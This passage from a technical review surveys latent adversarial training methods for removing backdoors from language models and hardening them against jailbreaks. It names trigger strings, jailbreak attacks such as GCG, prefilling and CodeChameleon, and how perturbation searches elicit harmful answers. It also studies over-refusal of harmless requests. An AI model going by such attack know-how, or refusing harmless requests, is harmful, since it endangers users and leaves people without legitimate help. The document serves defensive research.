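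Sharing a perturbation among too many prompts can weaken the search. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks that learns many perturbations, each shared by a small batch of harmful prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, increasing the batch size from two prompts to eight made the perturbations better at producing harmful answers and the repaired model more robust. Beyond eight, both measures got worse, apparently because few directions work well on a large and varied set of prompts. BEEAR nevertheless succeeded with 150 prompts per search, possibly because a backdoor gives the search a single strong effect to find, whereas an ordinary model may comply with different harmful requests for different reasons.

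#### Targeted LAT on five backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues tested per-prompt perturbations on five backdoored models of the kind Rando and Tramèr developed. As in the BEEAR tests, the defender knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but not what triggered it.

The repair uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer, c, is the preferred one, and the other, r, is the rejected one. With P for the probability that the current model gives an answer and P₀ for the probability that a frozen copy gives it, the loss is

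$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P_0(c \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P(r \mid x)}{P_0(r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. Before training, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model's probability of c relative to r rises above the copy's.

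The inner search uses the same loss with c and r swapped, and adds δ to the current model's activations but not to the copy's. Suppose β is 0.1 and the search finds a perturbation that raises the harmful answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the harmless answer's by 10. The difference inside the brackets becomes 2, and the search's loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.13. The repair then trains the model to prefer the harmless answer while this perturbation is applied.

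The pairs came from a public collection of human preferences released by Anthropic, so the harmful answers did not come from the backdoored models' responses to the trigger. Each run took 1,024 steps with 16 pairs per step. Sheshadri and colleagues alternated these steps with ordinary DPO on helpful answers, without a perturbation. They scored the models' answers with a reward model that rates safer answers higher. The first three columns of scores below are for prompts with the trigger, and the last is for prompts without it.

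| Trigger | Before repair | After DPO | After DPO with LAT | After DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SpyL4bb` | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| `23\/**9821;` | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| `ILoveAppleJuice` | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

DPO alone improved the scores somewhat but left them all negative. On the fifth model, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata", it left a score of −12.71 and slightly strengthened the backdoor. Adding LAT made a large difference on every model. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the removal as very successful in every case, but it seems incomplete, because the last two columns show that the trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points on three of the models in the table and by almost 4 points on the model with the "ILoveAppleJuice" trigger.

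In a further test, the defender had approximate triggers that a team in an earlier competition had reconstructed. Adding these to the training prompts helped DPO on some models. It raised the score for "SpyL4bb" from −1.27 to 0.59, but the score for "ILoveAppleJuice" stayed near −4. DPO with LAT and no trigger information scored higher than DPO with approximate triggers on all four models in the table. Combining LAT with the approximate triggers scored higher still, reaching 3.38 for "SpyL4bb".

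The experiment shows that perturbations help DPO remove these backdoors, but it does not test whether each prompt needs its own perturbation. BEEAR's model 6 has the same "CalatheaOrnata" trigger, but the two groups used different training data, repair losses and layers, so comparing their scores can't show whether shared or per-prompt perturbations work better.

### What the search aims at

An untargeted search needs only an example of good behaviour. In the notation used for BEEAR, where $L_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)$ is the loss on answer y when δ is present, Casper and colleagues solve

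$$\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon}\; L_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, \delta_i)$$

for each example, where $y_i$ is the correct answer. They chose this objective because they wanted to protect models against failures that nobody has thought of yet, for which no bad examples exist. Withstanding perturbations to the activations was never the purpose in itself. The hope is that some of those perturbations resemble what an unknown trigger or a new kind of attack does inside the model. The results were mixed. In most of their tests the method improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks, but under some settings it made a backdoored language model more responsive to its trigger.

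A targeted search instead minimises the loss on a chosen bad answer, $\tilde y_i$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon}\; L_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i, \delta_i)$$

Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted searches on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The untargeted search pushed the model away from refusing without pushing it towards a harmful answer. The resulting model resisted most jailbreaks about as well as the model trained with the targeted search, or slightly worse. It did much worse against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and against GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of odd-looking tokens that makes the model comply. Like the targeted search, both attacks push the model towards the start of a compliant answer, which may explain the difference. The untargeted version harmed the model's general abilities less.

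#### Moving towards one answer and away from another

Most targeted searches also push the model away from the good answer, and the form of this second term matters. BEEAR subtracts the loss on the good answer. Against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues use a different expression. Written for a harmful answer r and a refusal c, the two inner objectives are:

$$\text{BEEAR:}\;\; -\log P(r) + \log P(c) \qquad\quad \text{targeted LAT:}\;\; -\log P(r) - \log\big(1 - P(c)\big)$$

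Both objectives fall as r becomes more likely and c becomes less likely. But log P(c) has no lower limit, so BEEAR's search can keep improving its score by making an already unlikely refusal even less likely. With one-token answers, for example, lowering P(c) from 0.01 to 0.0001 improves the BEEAR objective by 4.6. Raising P(r) from 0.001 to 0.1 would improve it by the same amount but change the model's behaviour far more. In the targeted LAT objective, the same drop in P(c) gives an improvement of only about 0.01, so once the refusal is unlikely, nearly all further progress has to come from making the harmful answer more likely.

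#### How exact the target needs to be

The search target need not match the behaviour the defender wants to remove. BEEAR succeeded with "Sure" as the target, and Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded with harmful text from an unrelated dataset. Merzouk and colleagues used no harmful requests at all. Their search looks for perturbations that make the model answer "I agree with this statement" to unpleasant descriptions of itself, and the repair trains the model to disagree. The ASR on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, still fell to nearly zero for Qwen3-8B. With the same settings, the ASR for Mistral-7B fell from 79% to 33% on direct requests and from 78% to 3% under GCG.

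Merzouk and colleagues also trained control models with the answers shuffled, with statements about irrelevant traits, and with the answers reversed, so that the repair taught the model to agree with statements like "I insult people". These controls could also reach a low ASR, but they severely damaged the model's general abilities. Enough adversarial training on almost any target may stop a model from giving harmful answers, partly because the model stops giving good answers of any kind. The original pairing lowered the ASR while keeping the model useful, which is better evidence for the choice of target than the low ASR alone.

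### Many directions and no target

Chen and colleagues argue that searching for one fixed answer prepares the model for only one kind of failure. Real jailbreaks can lead a model to comply directly, play a villain, answer in another language or hide the harmful content in a piece of code. Their method therefore looks for many perturbations that each change the model's internal state a lot, and in a different way from the others, without specifying a harmful answer.

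The search learns K vectors, $v_1, \dots, v_K$, each of length 1. It multiplies a vector by a fixed strength λ and adds the result at every token position in an early layer, then measures the effect in a later one. Let $\Delta h(x, v_k)$ be the resulting change in the later layer's activations for the harmful prompt x. For each vector, the average change over a batch of N prompts is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta h(x_i, v_k)$$

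The average change is large only if the vector has a similar effect on all the prompts. If it moves two prompts' activations by 4 units each in the same direction, the average change has length 4, but if it moves them in opposite directions, the changes cancel and the average is zero.

The K averages form the columns of a matrix C, and the search maximises the matrix's nuclear norm:

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K}\; \|C\|_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v_k\| = 1 \text{ for every } k$$

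The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose two vectors have average changes of lengths 3 and 4. If both changes point the same way, C has one non-zero singular value, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and the nuclear norm is 5. If they are perpendicular, the singular values are 3 and 4, and the norm is 7. The search can therefore improve its score by making the changes larger or less alike.

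This objective produces harmful answers even though it doesn't refer to harm. The prompts are harmful requests that the model normally refuses, so a large change in its internal state is likely to disrupt the refusal. Chen and colleagues tracked one search that used 64 vectors over nine updates. The share of answers counted as harmful was 17% with the initial random vectors, rose to 72% after two updates, and then stayed between 62% and 72%.

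They also tracked the effective rank of C, which is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. It roughly counts the distinct directions the changes occupy. In the example with lengths 3 and 4, it is 1 when the changes point the same way and 49/25, or about 2, when they are perpendicular. With 64 vectors, the effective rank started at 55, fell to 22 after the first update and recovered to between 39 and 46. The first update mostly made the changes stronger, and later ones spread them out again. By the end, different vectors produced recognisably different kinds of answer, including role-play, code, other languages and plain compliance.

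#### Scores against earlier methods

Chen and colleagues compared the full method, including the repair, with four earlier ones. Besides targeted LAT, these were ReFAT, which uses a single perturbation that suppresses refusal; Deep-Refusal, which removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and positions; and DAT, which generates more varied prompts but still aims at a fixed harmful answer. They attacked each repaired model with seven kinds of jailbreak and scored its answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader. Averaging the published scores over the seven attacks, with lower scores meaning a safer model, gives:

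| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| DAT | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The target-free method has the best average on all three models. The widest gap is on CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises the request in code. On Qwen, the target-free method reduced the CodeChameleon score from 23.3 to 6.3, while the earlier methods reduced it only to between 18.9 and 20.2. This fits the idea that training against many kinds of failure helps with attacks that a single target misses.

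On Llama, CodeChameleon accounts for almost three-quarters of the method's advantage over DAT, and the differences on other attacks are much smaller. Targeted LAT was slightly better there against few-shot attacks, which put examples of harmful answers in the prompt, scoring 6.8 versus 7.5.

#### Diversity or number?

To find out why the method works, Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that differed only in the perturbations:

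- no perturbation
- one direction aimed at a fixed answer
- all 512 directions from a target-free search
- the 64 most dissimilar of those 512

The version with no perturbation learned the refusals fastest but was the easiest to jailbreak. Training with a single targeted direction helped, but the two target-free versions were much more robust. The version trained on 64 directions did as well as the one trained on all 512, against jailbreaks and when the experimenters added all 512 perturbations in turn.

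Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the variety of failures in training, not from the number of directions. Their result shows that most of the 512 directions were redundant. But they didn't train a version on 64 similar directions, or on 64 picked at random, so the experiment can't show how much choosing dissimilar ones contributed. In a separate test that changed only the number of directions, robustness improved a great deal between 16 and 64 and only slightly after that, so 64 may be enough however they are picked. The targeted version differs from the others both in having a target and in having only one direction.

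The method has another limitation for removing backdoors, which Chen and colleagues did not test. On a model like BEEAR's model 8, a search for any large change in the activations is unlikely to find one that makes the model write working code with a security hole. A defender who cares about one specific behaviour will probably still need to give the search a target.

### How large the perturbation may be

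If δ can be any size, the search can overwrite the prompt's activations entirely. The repair would then train the model to refuse in internal states that no real prompt produces. If δ is too small, it won't bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the repair will have nothing to correct.

Unlike BEEAR, targeted LAT limits the length of the perturbation, separately at each layer. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of limits in every experiment to find a good one. They report that perturbation size, the choice of layers and the dataset all strongly affected their results. Merzouk and colleagues found their method less sensitive to perturbation size. The ASR kept falling as they raised the limit ε, but increases beyond 1 made little difference. They set ε to 6 for all three of their models.

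Chen and colleagues instead found a peak at λ = 15 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Raising λ from 5 to 15 made the perturbations far more effective and the repaired model more robust. Above 15, the perturbed model's answers became more varied but less harmful, probably because it was losing coherence. The repaired model also became slightly less robust and refused more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues used 1.5 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a tenth of the value for Qwen, so a length chosen for one model can work poorly on another.

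#### Measuring size relative to normal activations

The right size varies partly because activations have no natural unit. They also vary much more along some directions than others. If their standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a perturbation of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first and ten standard deviations along the second, but both count the same under a simple limit on length.

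Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and measuring the perturbation in the rescaled space. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it when training Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less but kept more of its general abilities. They also switched to training a small set of added weights at the same time, so the effect of whitening alone is unclear. Casper and colleagues tested a similar normalised distance and found no clear difference from the ordinary one. They also clipped each perturbed activation to the range of values that occurred naturally in the same batch.

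Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, avoid choosing a length by copying it from the activation. If h is the activation and δ is any vector, they rescale δ to

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's numbers. Without this step, random perturbations reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to gibberish. The perplexity of its answers, a measure of how unlikely the text is, was about 623,000, compared with 702 with rescaling. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct the step made little difference. The likely reason is that a random vector of 4,096 standard normal numbers has a length of about 64, which could be far too large for one model's activations and not for another's.

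Under Gu and colleagues' formula, each perturbation is as large as the activation h it changes, although they describe the perturbations as small. The formula gives the perturbation the same mean and standard deviation as h, so it also has the same length.

### Does the search matter?

Gu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a search is necessary, since their training method, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), uses random directions. They first added a random vector at every layer of eight models, one layer at a time, and recorded 4,862 cases in which this turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. They then trained six of the models to give their original safe answers while a random vector disturbed one of the layers that had proved fragile.

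Training lasted only 20 steps. To protect the models' other abilities, Gu and colleagues then blended the new weights with the old ones, keeping as much of the change as they could without lowering the score on a test of common-sense reasoning by more than five percentage points. The ASR under random perturbations, averaged over the most fragile layer and its neighbours, fell from 57% to 22% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it fell only from 35% to 28%. That model kept a tenth of the weight change, while the other two kept half, which may explain much of the difference.

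The benefits carried over unevenly to other tests. On HEx-PHI, the ASR for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 62.8% to 15.7%. On AdvBench prompts not used in training, the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct barely changed, going from 45.5% to 44.5%. Gu and colleagues compare the trained models with the originals, not with models given the same training without the perturbations, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training on safe answers.

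Casper and colleagues more directly compared LAT, which searches for its perturbations, with training on random perturbations of the same length. In image classification, LAT produced the most robust models at every level of ordinary accuracy, both against 18 unfamiliar attacks and against backdoors the researchers had planted. The results were closer in text classification. LAT did best when a model balanced ordinary accuracy and robustness, but random perturbations or perturbed input embeddings sometimes did better when a model strongly favoured one over the other.

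Gu and colleagues also compared random and gradient-based directions as attacks on unrepaired models. At the most vulnerable layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the random attack succeeded on 41% of harmful prompts and the gradient-based attack on 82%. The random attack's success rate depends on the seed, ranging from 42% to 65% across three seeds in a separate test. The formula for the gradient-based attack is also puzzling because it adds the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer, which would normally make that answer less likely. The comparison still suggests that some directions are much more damaging than a typical random one, but it may understate what a proper targeted search could do.

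A good direction need not come from a search, however. ReFAT subtracts the average activation on harmful prompts from the average on harmless ones, and uses the difference as its perturbation:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}}\big[h(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}}\big[h(x)\big]$$

Adding this vector to a harmful prompt's activations makes the later layers process the prompt as harmless, so the model tends to comply. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, ReFAT did about as well as targeted LAT, with slightly better averages on Qwen and Mistral and a slightly worse one on Llama. For ordinary harmful requests, a subtraction can therefore replace the inner search with little loss in performance. The same method works for a backdoor only if the defender has prompts that contain the trigger, which Kim and colleagues had but BEEAR's defender does not.

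## Repairing the model while keeping its useful abilities

Once the inner search has found a perturbation, the outer repair must change the weights so that the perturbation stops working, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. These aims conflict. A model that refuses every request is useless, but it minimises a loss that measures only harm because it never gives a harmful answer. The repair loss therefore needs other terms to rule that model out.

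### The terms of the repair loss

BEEAR's repair loss rewards safe answers under the perturbation and ordinary answers without it. Sheshadri and colleagues add a third term when they train models against jailbreaks. For a harmful prompt x with a refusal c and a harmful answer r, their loss is

$$L \;=\; \underbrace{-\log P(c \mid x,\delta)}_{\text{toward the refusal}} \;\; \underbrace{-\,\log\big(1-P(r \mid x,\delta)\big)}_{\text{away from the harmful answer}} \;+\; \underbrace{L_{\text{ordinary}}}_{\text{preserve other behaviour}}$$

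The first two terms are the inner search's objective with the two answers swapped, and both include the perturbation δ. The third term uses harmless prompts with no perturbation.

The toward term gives the model an answer to learn. The away term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, including its later words. This could help when an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model, because the toward term only teaches the model to refuse at the start of an answer.

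A simpler away term would be gradient ascent, which raises the cross-entropy loss on the harmful answer. BEEAR's inner search does the same to the refusal. In both cases, the drawback is that the total loss keeps falling as an already unlikely answer becomes even less likely. The −log(1 − P) term shrinks towards zero once the harmful answer is unlikely.

### Why a penalty alone is not enough

Lowering the probability of one bad answer does not determine which answer replaces it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains how this can leave a backdoor working in models that sort texts into classes, such as news stories into world, sports, business and science. The backdoor's trigger makes the model choose the class the attacker wants.

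Suppose a defender has examples containing the trigger and uses gradient ascent to make the attacker's class less likely. If $p_k$ is the probability of class k and $z_k$ its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, a step of size η changes the logits as follows:

$$z_{\text{attacker}} \leftarrow z_{\text{attacker}} - \eta\,(1-p_{\text{attacker}}), \qquad z_k \leftarrow z_k + \eta\,p_k \;\;\text{for every other class}$$

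The logit of each other class rises in proportion to the probability that class already has. For example, the model might give a sports story containing the trigger probabilities of 0.90 for world, 0.06 for business, 0.02 for sports and 0.02 for science. The logit for business then rises three times as fast as the one for sports. Once the probability of "world" has fallen far enough, the model answers "business", so the trigger now causes a different mistake. Earlier research observed this effect and called it trigger shifting.

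The same arithmetic applies to a language model's next-token probabilities. Lowering the probability of "Sure" raises the other tokens' probabilities in proportion to their current values, so "Absolutely" may gain more than the first word of a refusal. The toward term prevents this by specifying which tokens should become more likely.

#### Evidence from text classifiers

A defender who counts only how often the trigger produces the attacker's class can miss trigger shifting. In one test, Chapagain and colleagues repaired a Llama-2 model that classified film reviews and had a backdoor triggered by an unusual sentence structure. They compared their method with negative preference optimisation, which treats the triggered outputs as answers to avoid. After negative preference optimisation, only 6% of the reviews at risk still flipped to the attacker's class, compared with 20% after their method.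 But when all the reviews contained the trigger, the model repaired with negative preference optimisation classified 66.9% of them correctly, compared with 79.4% for the model repaired with their method and 79.0% for a model retrained from scratch on clean data.

The competing method's result had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points over three runs, so the problem may have been severe in only some of them. The published comparison also lists only the strongest competing method in each setting, which is never plain gradient ascent. The case against plain gradient ascent therefore relies on the derivation and the earlier research.

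The proposed method trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger, which is the goal BEEAR's defender has but cannot train on directly. Writing $x^t$ for a text x with the trigger added, f for the model's output probabilities, h for its hidden activations and $\theta_0$ for the weights before the repair, the loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x)\big)\Big] + 0.1\,\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big] + 0.05\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

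The first term in the repair objective is the usual loss on clean examples. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The third aligns the hidden activations, and the last penalises changes to the weights.

In 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the method came closer than the strongest rival to the retrained model's accuracy on triggered texts. It had the lower rate of flips to the attacker's class in only 17. Removing the weight penalty did more damage than removing either of the terms that compare triggered and clean texts. For a Qwen model on news stories, removing the penalty raised the flip rate from 9% to 41%. Chapagain and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty prevents trigger shifting, but the flip rate counts only flips to the attacker's original class, so it can't support that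 conclusion.

The method needs an estimate of the trigger. The experimenters obtained theirs by looking for suspicious clusters in the poisoned training data, which BEEAR's defender does not have. The experiments also cover only classifiers, so they are better evidence for the warning about penalties than for a way to repair chatbots.

### Preserving ordinary behaviour

Zeng and colleagues tested how much BEEAR depends on its utility set by varying the number of ordinary examples used to repair model 1. With no ordinary examples, the model's MT-Bench score fell sharply as the backdoor weakened. Nearly all the remaining training answers were refusals, so the loss did not penalize the model for refusing ordinary questions too. The ratio of ordinary to harmful examples made little difference as long as it was above zero.

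A second test used totals of 0, 50, 100 and 150 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough to preserve the score. Zeng and colleagues describe 50 as roughly the minimum, but they tested no number between 0 and 50, so a smaller set might also work. They ran this test on only one model and one benchmark.

#### Interleaved fine-tuning

The simplest way to use ordinary examples is to keep training on them with the usual cross-entropy loss. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for Llama-2 by alternating adversarial training with fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public collection of chat conversations.

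One drawback is that the model learns to imitate the examples, whether or not they are better than its own answers. Suppose a user asks how to sharpen a knife. The original model starts its reply with "Use" with probability 0.80, "Hold" with probability 0.19 and "I", the start of "I cannot help", with probability 0.01. If the example answer starts with "Hold", the loss on that token is −ln 0.19, or about 1.66, and training makes "Hold" more likely even though the model's behaviour needs no correction. If a weaker model wrote the examples, imitating them can lower the quality of a stronger model's answers.

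#### A KL penalty

The alternative is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and penalise differences from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With $P_0(w)$ for the original model's probability of token w and P(w) for the retrained model's, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P) = \sum_w P_0(w)\,\log\frac{P_0(w)}{P(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose the repair halves the probabilities of "Use" and "Hold" in the knife example, to 0.40 and 0.095, and raises "I" to 0.505. The divergence is then 0.99 × ln 2 + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.505), or about 0.65. Training to reduce it lowers the chance of a refusal and moves "Use" and "Hold" back towards their original probabilities.

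Sheshadri and colleagues used this penalty for Llama-3 and found that it generally worked better than interleaved fine-tuning. They suggest that it helps most when the ordinary examples are worse than the model's own answers.

A backdoored model's frozen copy has the backdoor too. The penalty uses prompts without the trigger, so it should not teach the model to keep the backdoor. But if planting the backdoor damaged the model's ordinary abilities, the penalty would preserve that damage. Fine-tuning on good answers could repair some of it.

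#### KL under the perturbation

Both of these approaches perturb the model's activations only on harmful prompts, so during training a perturbation always means the model should refuse. The model could learn to refuse whenever it detects a similar perturbation, regardless of what the user asked.

Chen and colleagues instead apply the perturbations to ordinary prompts as well. For an ordinary prompt z and a perturbation $v_k$ from the search, their penalty is

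$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid z)\;\|\;P(\cdot \mid z, v_k)\big)$$

summed over the tokens of the original model's answer. The frozen copy runs without the perturbation and the retrained model runs with it. To satisfy both parts of the loss, the model must refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones under the same perturbation, so it has to use the content of the request to tell them apart. This is a good reason to expect fewer needless refusals, but the experiments vary the perturbations and leave the penalty alone, so they don't show how much it contributes.

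### A four-term recipe

A 2026 system combines most of these ideas. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, run language models inside secure hardware so that people can ask questions about one another's private documents. A model may say in which century a conquest took place, for example, without revealing names that the document's owner has marked as sensitive. The unwanted behaviour is disclosing those items, and the repair loss has four terms:

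| Term | Coefficient | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Toward | 1.0 | Giving a safe answer to a clean prompt |
| Away | 1.0 | Withholding the sensitive item under the perturbation |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | Answering ordinary prompts, without the perturbation |
| KL | 0.5 | Staying close to the original model |

The toward term here trains the model to give safe answers to clean prompts, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues keep the perturbation in that term. The away term has the form −log(1 − P), where P is a token's probability. It leaves out any token whose log-probability is already below −5 (a probability below about 0.7%), so the loss stops penalising tokens that the model is very unlikely to produce.

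The coefficients determine how much the repair can change ordinary behaviour in exchange for fewer leaks. If the probability of a sensitive item falls from 0.8 to 0.05, the away term falls from 1.61 to 0.05, a gain of 1.56. With a coefficient of 0.5, the KL divergence could rise by 3.1 before it cancelled that gain. Duddu and He write the divergence with the two models in the opposite order from the formula above, which makes it more sensitive to answers the original model would almost never give. In the knife example, this raises the divergence from 0.65 to 1.64. Half of 1.64 is still well below 1.56, so under these two terms alone, the reduction in leaks would outweigh that many new refusals. The fine-tuning term further discourages such refusals.

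In each training step, the inner search takes eight gradient steps on perturbations at four layers, with each perturbation limited to a length of 2. The outer repair then updates the model twice. Training lasts 60 such steps. The table below gives results for answering questions about a document, averaged over five runs. Leaks are answers that repeat a sensitive item word for word. The accuracy column compares the original model with the complete system, which also has a filter that checks and rewrites answers.

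| Model | Leaks under attack, before → after training | Leaks on ordinary questions, before → after training | General accuracy, original → complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% → 18% | 1% → 9% | 62.5% → 57.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% → 11% | 2% → 5% | 72.0% → 67.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57% → 16% | 0% → 6% | 65.1% → 64.5% |

The training greatly reduced leaks under attack but slightly increased them on ordinary questions. On Gemma, it also increased leaks from 22% to 33% when the questioner asked the model to describe or spell out an item. These increases varied a lot between runs. The filter reduced the word-for-word leak rate to 5% or less in all these cases, so the complete system depends on the filter as well as the repair.

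The accuracy figures are also uncertain because they come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and Ministral's score had a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points between runs. The training included other questions from the same benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so the figures may understate the damage to abilities that the training did not cover.

### Retraining all the weights or only an adapter

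The repair can change every weight in the model, or it can freeze them and train a small addition called an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual kind. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, A and B, and uses

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the adapter has only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. B usually starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

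Chen and colleagues use adapters of rank 16 on all layers. Duddu and He use rank 64, which gives the adapters about 2.1% as many parameters as the model, and they chose adapters partly because training them takes fewer resources. An adapter also makes a KL penalty convenient, because switching off the adapter recovers the original model without a second copy of the weights.

The disadvantage of a low-rank change is that it might be too limited to remove a behaviour spread across many parts of the model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson's results suggest that this need not be a problem for backdoors. They removed most of the backdoors' effect in their two models with edits that each deleted one direction from a matrix's output, which is a rank-one change. A rank-16 adapter can represent such an edit, although training may not find it.

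No experiment here shows whether it is better to retrain every weight or to use adapters. Chapagain and colleagues retrained every weight in two small classifiers but used rank-8 adapters on three models with about seven billion parameters. Because the training method and the model size changed together, their effects cannot be separated.

### Did the repair make the models more helpful?

All eight of BEEAR's test models scored higher on MT-Bench after the repair than before. The gains ranged from 0.01 points for model 5 to 1.14 for model 6, on a ten-point scale. These gains do not necessarily mean that removing a backdoor improves a model, or even that it leaves its abilities unharmed.

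Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher scores after repair to the damage the attacks had done to the models beforehand. Model 4 scored 3.62 before the repair, while the clean Llama-2-7B-Chat they built it from can reach 6.37. The repair raised the score to 4.23, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Models 1 to 5 all came from the same clean model, and none scored above 5.65 after the repair.

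The comparison with the search for real tokens supports this explanation. With three tokens, that search left model 3's backdoor working on 87.5% of prompts, yet the MT-Bench score rose from 4.67 to 5.47. BEEAR removed most of the backdoor, but the score reached only 4.95. The improvement in helpfulness therefore did not depend on removing the backdoor, and probably came from the ordinary chat examples, which would have retaught the model some of what it lost when the attackers fine-tuned it on a narrow set of harmful prompts.

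A fairer test of what the perturbation costs would start from an undamaged model, and compare training with and without the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues ran several comparisons closer to this, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects:

- **Jailbreaks:** refusal training left Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 63.9%, almost exactly its original score. With perturbations to the input embeddings and hidden activations, it scored 61.3%.
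- **Forgetting Harry Potter:** adding LAT to the training lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 45.6% to 43.9%.
- **Forgetting hazardous biology and computer security:** adding LAT to the stronger of two existing methods cost 1.2 percentage points.
- **Backdoors:** adding LAT to DPO cost less than one point.

The perturbations lowered scores on this test by roughly one to three points. The drop is small compared with the improvements in robustness, but it contradicts the impression from MT-Bench that the repair doesn't reduce the model's useful abilities.

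### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

A general test of ability can miss specific damage such as over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a program. A model that has learned to refuse requests about killing may refuse this one too.

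Any kind of refusal training can cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the model links refusal to all the wording that harmful prompts share, including the harmless parts. A phrase such as "give detailed instructions for" could trigger refusal simply because it appears in many harmful examples.

The mathematics of a gradient step shows how the effect spreads. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model decides whether to refuse by computing a score w · h, where h is the prompt's activation vector and w is a vector of weights. A step that raises the score on a harmful prompt changes w to w + η$h_{\text{harmful}}$. The score on a harmless prompt then changes by

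$$\eta\; h_{\text{harmful}} \cdot h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Training on one prompt affects another more when the model represents the two similarly. For example, if the activation vectors for a harmful and a harmless prompt have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, an update that increases an output on the harmful prompt increases it 80% as much on the harmless one.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of coupling between gradients. It compares ordinary fine-tuning with a version that removes the component of each update that lies along a set of refusal directions. The optimiser then rescales the updates, which can restore some of that component, so the study also measures how much returns.

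#### Why perturbations can make it worse

Training under a perturbation adds a risk that the model will refuse harmless prompts. A successful perturbation makes the model process a harmful prompt as something it should answer, and the repair then teaches the model to refuse in that state. The closer that state is to the one a real harmless prompt produces, the greater this risk.

ReFAT makes the connection explicit, because its perturbation is the difference between the average activations on harmless and harmful prompts. Adding the full difference to every harmful prompt gives

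$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h(x)+\delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h(x)]$$

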